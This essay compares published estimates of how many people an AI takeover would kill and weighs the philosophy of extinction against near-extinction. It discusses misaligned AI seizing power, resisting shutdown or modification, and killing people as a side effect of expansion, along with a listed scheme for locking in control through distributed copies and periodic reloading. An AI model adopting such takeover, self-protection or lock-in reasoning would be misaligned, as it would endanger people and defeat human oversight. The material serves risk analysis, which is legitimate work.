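Christiano defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, which implies a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to everyone, and Christiano was not strict about the difference. His 46% total is the sum of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. In that sum, he relabeled the 9% as an "additional extinction probability".

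He warned that the numbers were rough guesses, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. He does not seem to have updated them. His September 2026 post about losing control of superintelligence gave no probabilities.

### Estimates that assume a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt gave a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power without compensating humans through deals that the systems mostly honor. He counts AI systems as misaligned if they egregiously violate their developers' intentions. If a takeover happens, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

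His definition of death includes changing people against their will so drastically that they become someone else. He defines extinction as a takeover leading to the death of all humans within 300 years, unless people made an informed choice to die out. He later said he expects most of the deaths within a few years, but that full extinction could take much longer. His 25% therefore includes some extinctions that a forecast for 2100 would exclude.

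In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin responded to Greenblatt in 2026 with a much higher estimate, that an average of 89% of humanity would die. He expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic than either. He thinks that if humans lost power to AI, it is more likely than not, and perhaps 80% likely or more, that the species would survive past 2100.

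Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are at the other extreme. They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025).

| Estimate | Event assumed | Deaths | Extinction |
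|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people govern the world | 50% chance that most people die | No figure |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025 | Misaligned AI seizes effectively all power | 50% of people on average | 25% within 300 years |
| Levin, 2026 | AI takeover | 89% of people on average | No separate figure |
| MacAskill, 2026 | Humans lose power to AI | No figure | Below 50%, perhaps 20% or less, by 2100 |
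| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Someone builds superintelligence with current methods | Everyone | Nearly certain |

Christiano and Greenblatt both give a figure of 50%, but Christiano's is the chance that more than half of humanity dies, while Greenblatt's is the average share of humanity that dies across all outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction.

Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In a comment on an earlier essay by Soares, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. In an undated edit, he lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to perhaps 20%. That is lower than the 25% he gave for extinction in 2025, even though extinction requires everyone to die.

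*Quick polls on AGI doom* also found the two outcomes equally likely, with median estimates of 15% for mass loss of life from AGI and 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life, but no more than 12 people answered.

### Three sources of death

Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people:

| Source of death | Chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
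|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| AI that aims to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% | No figure |

If these are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22%, close to his overall figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds roughly 25% of humanity to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half.

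The third source is the least important in Greenblatt's estimate. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI system might end up with goals that specifically concern them. He doubts that it would keep such narrow goals after thinking them over.

### The cost of sparing people

Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate. AI systems in control of the Earth might build power plants and factories so quickly that they boil the oceans, or break up the biosphere for energy and materials. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that this would kill everyone if AI had no reason to prevent it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

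Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would mine asteroids and also use the Earth's resources, since living things contain more energy than it takes to collect it. He is responding to the common objection that AI could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. The AI might also enclose the Sun to capture its energy, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them may be easier than watching them forever.

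Christiano replied to the essay that AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would give AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment. Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably reduce the resources AI could eventually reach by less than a billionth.

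This estimate of the cost assumes that AI can afford to wait. Greenblatt gives three reasons why a slight wish to spare people might not be enough:

- AI might be impatient, so that even a month's delay matters a great deal to it.
- Several AI systems might be racing each other, and any that slowed down to protect people could lose most of its share.
- AI might make mistakes, or never get around to such a tiny priority.

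Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to AI systems as a whole, but it could cause one of two rivals to lose a war. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

The argument that AI systems would need few resources to keep humans alive is also stronger against extinction than against mass death. MacAskill points out that current civilization uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that keeping the species alive would take only a tiny fraction of that. But an AI that wanted to preserve the species could keep a few thousand people in a shelter and let everyone else die. Greenblatt also notes that an AI with only a very weak motive to keep humans alive might still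 boil the oceans around such a shelter.

### Would AI care even slightly?

Since sparing people would take so few resources, Greenblatt's estimate depends largely on whether AI would have any motive to do it. AI might pick up a slight concern for humans in training, or it might spare them in order to trade with others who have that concern. For example, an AI that expects to meet aliens one day might keep humans alive because some of the aliens would give it something in return.

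A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. AI might spare humans because it expects powerful beings elsewhere to do something it values in return. It might also spare them because it suspects it is in a simulation run by someone who will reward it for kindness. Greenblatt thinks such trades could work even if very few of these beings care about humans, but AI would have to take the reasoning seriously.

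He gives an 85% chance that AI has at least a small motive of some kind, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). He raises the chance of avoiding mass death from industrial expansion to about 75%, partly because AI might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly.

One reader accepted this reasoning but put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader gave 1% to concern that comes from training, 1% to acausal trade with surviving humans in other branches of history, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a motive exists and works from about 70% to 12%. This one change moves the result most of the way from Greenblatt's view to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

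Another reader, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of one's resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Even if preserving the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy in a billion, the reader argued, AI would lose a hundred billion stars. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give that up. He compared it to people who would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

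The reply clarifies what the 85% refers to but doesn't show that it should be so high. Greenblatt concedes that an AI system that cares only about how the universe's matter is ultimately arranged would have no reason to favor existing people. He thinks concern for existing beings is a fairly natural kind of goal, while the reader thinks it is natural for humans but not for the kind of AI that training produces.

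Yudkowsky and Soares answer differently in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI could care about people in many ways, few of which people would like. An AI system with a drive to preserve humans might edit them first, as people might edit parasites out of nature if they could. It might count all life forms equally and build a paradise for nematodes, or upload human brains into a simulation that one of the uploads then rules until the stars die out.

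In several of the argument's examples, though, people are still alive. In one, they live on a small habitable world where AI grants their cruel wishes as well as their kind ones. In another, AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that people would not flourish than that nobody would survive.

Soares told Christiano that he was not highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity, in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that AI had turned into a computer. He had not thought much about such cases because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

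### How violent would the takeover be?

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost no one. Weaker AI would probably kill more, because it would have more trouble securing power while people could still resist. Very capable AI might face little threat from people, and might even keep some as allies for a while. Failed attempts by other AI systems could kill many people before a takeover succeeds.

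Levin expects few outcomes in between. This forecast does not assume a takeover:

| Share of people that superintelligence kills | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Everyone, or all but a tiny fraction kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Levin gives four reasons. First, people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either defeat AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Second, hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Third, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead AI to kill about half of humanity. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody, although roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Fourth, AI may behave irrationally and kill people even when doing so greatly harms its own interests.

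The airliner comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that passengers are all in the same place and humanity is not. A war or plague that kills billions of people may not reach everyone, as many XPT participants pointed out. People who resist can also surrender before the attacker has killed most of them. In another online discussion, a commenter who expected a takeover to involve war with weapons of mass destruction, mass killing or extreme environmental damage put the likely death toll at around a billion, or about 12% of humanity, which is in the middle range that Levin considers unlikely.

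If Levin is right, AI is almost as likely to kill at least 95% of humanity as it is to kill at least 10%. Both probabilities must be between 29% and 37%, so they differ by at most 8 percentage points. The chance of literal extinction could be lower than 29%, because Levin includes the zoo scenario, in which some people survive, in that figure.

Greenblatt's figures imply a larger gap between the chance of extinction and the chance that at least 10% of people die. If takeovers that don't cause extinction kill 35% of people on average, at least 28% of them must kill 10% or more. The overall chance that a takeover kills at least 10% of humanity is then at least 46%, compared with 25% for extinction. The extinction ratio for takeovers is therefore between 0.25 and about 0.55. The XPT's ratios of 0.18 and 0.25 were at or below the low end of this range, but they also covered AI disasters without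 a takeover.

Levin's average of 89% seems to leave out takeovers that kill 1% of people or fewer. If half of humanity dies in the middle cases, the average share killed across the 37% of futures with more than 1% dead is (29 + 4) / 37, which is also 89%. If another 10 percentage points of Levin's forecast were takeovers with almost no deaths, the average would fall to about 70%.

### MacAskill's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

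Yudkowsky and Soares expect both a takeover and the deaths that follow it. As Kraus summarizes their book, developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result, so the systems will end up with strange goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that people are obstacles to almost any goal an AI system might have, because they could switch it off or change it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. Yudkowsky has put one journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%.

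In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill set out an alternative view in which the existential risk from AI takeover is high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%. In a podcast, he had put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, though he said it depends on the exact definition. He asks how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident that no safety work done now will be enough, even with help from AI and the extra time that other precautions might provide.

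Kraus raises similar doubts, asking how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. These questions are all about whether a takeover happens, but much of the disagreement comes from a different question, what AI would do to people afterwards. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about the deaths. With a 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone, that implies about a 9% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25). MIRI's 90% is about ten times as high. To reach it, Shlegeris would have to raise both the chance of a takeover and the chance that a takeover kills everyone to at least 90%.

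Greenblatt himself thinks that moderate differences over how many people would die should not change anyone's priorities much.

### Evidence from other cases

All of these estimates rest on judgments about AI that nobody has built. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses reference classes as evidence, which are sets of comparable cases such as earlier inventions or the arrival of a more intelligent species. Depending on how he combined them, the average chance that superhuman AI would cause extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. The average share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from about 16% to 26%.

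Freitas-Groff concludes that the expected degree of AI control far exceeds the chance of extinction. However, this degree of control is a share of resources, not a probability of takeover. AI could manage a fifth of the economy while people remained in charge, or even while making them better off. The comparison is evidence that AI could become very powerful without killing everyone, but it doesn't show how many people would survive if AI took all the power.

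The gap also depends on which cases he includes. These are his weighted averages for events over 50 years:

| Reference class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species arrives | 6.7% of other species | 6.0% of resources |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% chance | 13.7% chance |
| Governments and corporations | Not estimated | 20% of resources |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% chance | 30.5% of the economy |

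The last figure must contain an error or use incomplete weights, since its lowest input was 34.3%. The 3.9% for inventions depends heavily on a starting assumption, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, seven dangerous inventions without an extinction would still imply about a 6% chance that the eighth would cause one.

The arrival of a more intelligent species is the case most like a takeover, and its average for extinction is slightly higher than its average for control. The extinction average combines results ranging from no extinctions to the loss of 67% of species. The highest figures come from cases such as the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their lands.

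## Is extinction much worse than the death of nearly everyone?

The best-known argument that extinction is far worse than a disaster with a few survivors comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 83 million people alive, so Parfit was claiming that the last 83 million deaths matter more than the first 8.2 billion.

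His reason was the length of the future. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole period were a single day, civilization so far would have lasted less than half a second. Survivors of the war that killed 99% of people could have descendants for the rest of that period.

The argument needs three premises:

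- It matters morally whether future people get to exist.
- There could be very many of them.
- The survivors of the 99% war would probably rebuild.

Parfit said little about the third premise in this passage, but it turns out to affect the result more than the second.

### An example with 800 billion future lives

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that another 800 billion will live if civilization continues. Extinction then costs 808 billion lives. The 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and it also costs the 800 billion future lives if the survivors never recover. With a probability of recovery r, the expected loss is:

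Loss from the 99% war = 7.92 billion + (1 − r) × 800 billion

This treats every life as equally valuable and recovery as all or nothing.

| Lives that count | Chance of recovery | Loss from the 99% war | Loss from extinction | Extinction compared with the 99% war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and future | 100% | 7.92 billion | 808 billion | 102 times as bad |
| Present and future | 90% | 87.92 billion | 808 billion | About 9 times as bad |
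| Present and future | 50% | 407.92 billion | 808 billion | Twice as bad |
| Present and future | 0% | 807.92 billion | 808 billion | Almost equally bad |
| Present only | Any | 7.92 billion | 8 billion | 1% worse |

Parfit claimed that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With a 90% chance of recovery, the first difference is about 720 billion lives, eight times the second. With a 50% chance, the first is slightly smaller than the second (400 billion against 408 billion). He is therefore right only if recovery is more likely than not, and a longer future does not change this.

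The chance of recovery, r, also limits how much worse extinction can be. If the future is very large, extinction is about 1 / (1 − r) times as bad as the 99% war, so a 90% chance of recovery makes it about 10 times as bad. Rendall, who has written on the ethics of extinction, cites an estimate that killing 100% would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%. In this example, extinction is at most 102 times as bad, even if recovery is certain. For extinction to be a million times as bad, it would have to prevent at least 8 million billion future lives, and the chance that survivors of the 99% war never recover would have to be less than one in a million.

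### Do future lives count?

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. An extra happy life therefore improves the world, and preventing 800 billion such lives is an enormous loss. Classical utilitarians accept this view, and Parfit expected them to agree with him about extinction.

But the total view implies that, however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and could not accept it. He looked for a theory that avoids it without creating equally serious problems, and admitted he had not found one.

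One alternative is to care about the average quality of life instead of the total. Parfit tested this with a case that resembles a 99% loss. A new disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough antidote for France, which has less than 1% of the world's population today. The French end up slightly worse off, but the average still rises because people in other countries would have had good lives that were not quite as good as those of the French. On the average view, it would be better if only France survived, which Parfit considered absurd.

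Person-affecting views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion differently. Strict versions hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction is then just 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people.

The main difficulty for these views is that large policies change who is born. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that causes a deadly accident centuries later. Under a different policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so the victims would never have lived. If their lives were still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Choosing it still seems wrong, and Parfit concluded that the objection cannot be that it harms someone in the ordinary sense.

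One compromise is to count possible future people, but for less than people alive now. Even a small weight matters when there could be so many future people. If each future life counts for a tenth of a present one and the chance of recovery is 90%, extinction is 5.5 times as bad as the 99% war. If each counts for a hundredth, extinction is still 1.8 times as bad.

Members of the public are divided on this premise. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), the average answer was 4.45, slightly above the midpoint.

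### How many people could live in the future?

Nick Bostrom's "conservative" estimate is 10^16 (10 million billion) future lives. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and that each lives for a century. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculated that the Milky Way could support about 10^36 lives.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such figures are far too high as forecasts. They come from multiplying the number of people a place could support by the time it could support them, which ignores the chance that humanity dies out much sooner or that people have fewer children than they could.

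If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − risk) / risk. A risk of 20% gives four more centuries, which reduces Bostrom's estimate to 4 billion lives. A risk of 1% gives 99 centuries and about 100 billion lives. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about two in a million per century and keep it there.

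This formula gives roughly the 800 billion lives in the example if 8 billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 1%.

Falling birth rates could reduce the number of future people much further. The global average is about 2.3 children per woman, down from more than 5 in 1965. In 2022 the rate was 1.1 in South Korea and 1.3 in Italy. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the global average settles at 1.66. At that rate, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

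Critics of Thorstad object to assuming a constant, high risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will last a billion years or that it won't. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that a well-known estimate of extinction risk, 0.1% a year, is at least ten times too high, which would put the risk at most at about 1% a century.

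Uncertainty about the risk greatly raises the expected number of lives. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it falls permanently to 0.001%. With 8 billion people in each century, the first possibility contributes about 32 billion expected lives and the second about 8 trillion. Thorstad acknowledges that preventing extinction could regain a high value if risk soon falls to a permanently low level, but he mostly sets that hypothesis aside. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that advanced technology might create enormous well-being in a short time, even if humanity is doomed in the long run.

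The same uncertainty applies to birth rates. Projecting a decline over many centuries requires assuming that neither culture nor technology will reverse it. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups with the most children, and that washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the decline. Those are good reasons to doubt a quick reversal, but they give little evidence about birth rates in the year 3000.

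For the comparison between the two wars, most of this disagreement makes surprisingly little difference:

| Future lives without a catastrophe | Extinction compared with the 99% war, 90% chance of recovery | 50% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 3.5 times as bad | 1.7 times |
| 800 billion | 9.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 8 trillion | 9.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 million billion | 10.0 times | 2.0 times |

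Once future people greatly outnumber present people, adding more of them increases the expected loss from both wars in nearly the same proportion. Only the lowest projection changes the result much, and it is hard to reconcile with a full recovery. If 83 million survivors also had 1.66 children per woman, their numbers would keep falling. They would need larger families to rebuild, and if people can return to larger families after a war, they might also do so in peacetime.

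Low birth rates also make smaller disasters matter more compared with extinction. Thorstad cites research by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden in which wars and famines in the coming decades could have as much as a tenth or a hundredth of extinction's effect on the number of future lives.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

Recovery requires the survivors to get through the first decades and their descendants to regain advanced technology. Luisa Rodriguez studied these requirements separately, the first in *The likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* and the second in a later post on whether a collapse could cause indefinite technological stagnation. She described the earlier study as only a first step. If each requirement has a 95% chance of being met, the chance of recovery is about 90%.

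Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on the subject, thinks neither extinction after a collapse nor a permanent collapse is likely. He said this in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

Forecasters on Metaculus are less optimistic. They gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million by 2100. In *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, 31 forecasters gave a 60.6% chance of recovery if people survive those 20 years. Together, these forecasts imply about a 47% chance of recovery (0.78 × 0.606). With 800 billion future lives at stake, extinction would then be a little less than twice as bad as the death of 95% of people.

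That 47% is probably too low for Parfit's argument. A population that reached 5 billion in 3500 would count as a failure on Metaculus, but the delay would matter little over a billion years. A civilization of 1 billion people might also flourish without ever reaching 5 billion. On the other hand, a 99% loss would leave only about a fifth as many people as the 400 million in the question. At 1% growth a year, they would take about 410 years to reach 5 billion.

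The chance of recovery also depends on the cause. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to cope with a ruined world, but the attacks would be over. AI systems that had killed 99% of humanity to take control might still be in control, and could prevent the survivors from rebuilding. The chance of recovery would then be close to zero, and extinction would be hardly any worse, unless life under AI control was itself worth preserving.

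### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Parfit also expected agreement from a second group, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world. They would regret extinction because the greatest achievements probably lie in the future. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics had especially far to go, because few people had studied it systematically before about 1960.

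Some philosophers put more weight on what already exists. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Extinction seems different because nobody would outlive them.

Samuel Scheffler's explanation is that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes a passage in which he lists some of the things that would disappear with humanity, including dancing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness. A person can want these to continue without believing that the world needs as many people as possible.

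Frick (2020) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it produces. On this view, the right response is to try to preserve humanity, much as one might try to preserve a great work of art.

These reasons support a large moral difference between 99% and 100% of people dying, without any estimate of future population. They also depend less on humanity fully recovering. If 83 million people survived and their number never grew, they could still sing, make friends and tell jokes, and humanity would still exist. Science would do worse, since a poor and scattered population might lose much of what people know today.

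However, Parfit's conclusion is harder to derive from them. He claimed that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the death of 8 billion people. Someone who accepts Frick's view still has to decide whether the value of humanity outweighs all those deaths, and there is no obvious way to compare the two.

Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species will come from the personal attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may favor survival for a time, but he is reasonably confident that they will eventually favor extinction.

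### Is extinction bad only because people die?

Torres divides the process of dying out, or "Going Extinct", from the condition that follows, "Being Extinct". Nearly everyone agrees that the first is bad if it involves suffering or early death. The disagreement is about whether the second adds anything:

- **Equivalence views:** extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths involved in dying out.
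- **Further-loss views:** the absence of humanity is an additional loss, and may be far worse than the deaths.
- **Pro-extinctionist views:** it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although most people who think so reject killing anyone to bring this about.

Suppose a disaster kills more and more people over a week. All supporters of further-loss and equivalence views, and most pro-extinctionists, would agree that it gets worse with each death. Supporters of further-loss views think the total badness jumps when the last person dies, supporters of equivalence views think it stops rising, and pro-extinctionists think the situation improves. Parfit held a further-loss view, and Torres holds an equivalence view with some qualifications.

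The views differ most clearly on extinction in which nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over about 120 years. On an equivalence view, this is not bad at all if people chose it freely. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

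Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion to Torres from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that existing people can object to a principle that allows others to kill them, cause them pain or leave them in despair about the end of humanity. But if extinction had no such effects on anyone against their will, nobody would have grounds to object, so it would not be wrong, even though future births and civilization would be lost.

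Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that people who might exist may have claims to exist. If so, causing extinction could wrong them as well as the people it kills. Critics would ask who holds such a claim if the person never comes to exist, which is the same problem that makes person-affecting views attractive.

Someone who holds an equivalence view can still think extinction would be terrible. Torres stresses that the violent death of more than 8 billion people would be horrendous, and that people cannot properly imagine suffering on that scale. People who knew they were the last generation might also suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not, because they could not take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

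That extra despair could make extinction more than 1% worse than the 99% war, even for somebody who ignores future lives, but only if people knew what was happening. The 83 million survivors of the 99% war would also suffer from grief, hunger and disease, perhaps for decades. If extinction were sudden, nobody would experience that aftermath, so counting suffering as well as deaths might make the two outcomes even closer.

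### What do most people think?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

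Participants saw one of five versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who thought that the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one:

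| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US and 196 at Oxford. A final sample had 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, recruited mainly through the effective altruism community.

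As Parfit expected, most people, about four in five members of the public, thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% of people dying was greater than the step from there to extinction. Schubert and colleagues explain this partly by sympathy for the immediate victims, which would be weaker for zebras or for people who become sterile. Sympathy can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the British participants and 71% of the Americans still chose the first step when people became sterile and nobody died. In the US, the results for this version did not differ significantly from those for the standard one.

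The other explanation is that people do not think about the long term unless prompted. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries. It may have worked partly by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted, though half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after reading it.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the further increase in the utopia version to the quality of the future. But participants in that version also read that humanity eventually returns to its original size after losing 80%, whereas the reminder described recovery only as a possibility. Certainty about recovery could explain some of the increase. A participant who valued future lives as much as Parfit did, but thought the survivors had only an even chance of recovering, would have been right to choose the first step in the standard version. Researchers could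 separate these explanations by asking participants how likely they think recovery is.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked why people think extinction is bad, but did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. In three surveys in the US and China, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad if humanity died out within about a century, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons that American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Many people therefore care about what extinction would end, even if they give it less weight than Parfit did.

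Their judgments about priorities are harder to explain on any of these moral views. The median American thought the chance of extinction this century would need to be 30% for preventing it to be society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. A 30% chance of extinction amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths among people alive today, not counting future people.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority, then asked the same about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it did not make people put extinction further ahead of issues such as healthcare and education. In a separate study, a short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not do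 so either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed.

People may also value the survival of humanity separately from the number of lives. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people prefer a longer future with fewer people at a time to a shorter, more crowded one. In one of their examples, a population of 1 million lasts for 300,000 years, which adds up to about as many years of human life as today's world population will live in the next 36 years. On the total view, the two futures would be equally good if the lives were equally happy, so a preference for the longer one is closer to Frick's view than to the classical utilitarians'.

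## Would survival without control be better than extinction?

Parfit thought extinction was much worse than a war that kills 99% of people because the survivors of the war could rebuild. An AI takeover could leave everyone alive and still prevent them from ever choosing their own future. On the total view, most of the value at stake lies in that future, so such a takeover could destroy nearly all of it.

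Human regimes have always ended, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for that research organization, MacAskill explains how a dominant power could use advanced AI to avoid all this:

1. Train an AI system to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
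2. Give the system control of the police and the military.
3. Store copies in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that later versions have not drifted from its goals.

MacAskill has human rulers in mind, but AI systems that seized power could protect their own goals in the same way. He is not confident that anyone will achieve such lasting control.

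A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to run a civilization, but AI systems that did so would probably build one of their own. MacAskill argues that anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long-term future must therefore believe that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none.

### Survivors in Bostrom's classes

Besides the bang, which is extinction, Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe are the crunch (humans never advance further), the shriek (an advanced successor achieves only a little of what was possible) and the whimper (an advanced civilization gradually loses what people value). AI outcomes with human survivors fit these classes roughly as follows:

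| Outcome | Closest class |
|---|---|
| AI keeps a few thousand people in a shelter | Crunch |
| People are comfortable but powerless | Crunch, or shriek if AI lets them become more advanced within narrow limits |
| AI makes people suffer | Crunch or shriek, depending on the same condition |
| People hand over one decision after another as civilization advances | Whimper, if what they value gradually disappears |

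The fit is imprecise because it is unclear whether AI systems count as successors. In one bang that Bostrom describes, a superintelligence annihilates humankind by turning the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. The superintelligence is intelligent and comes from Earth, so by calling this scenario a bang, he seems to have assumed that it doesn't count as a survivor.

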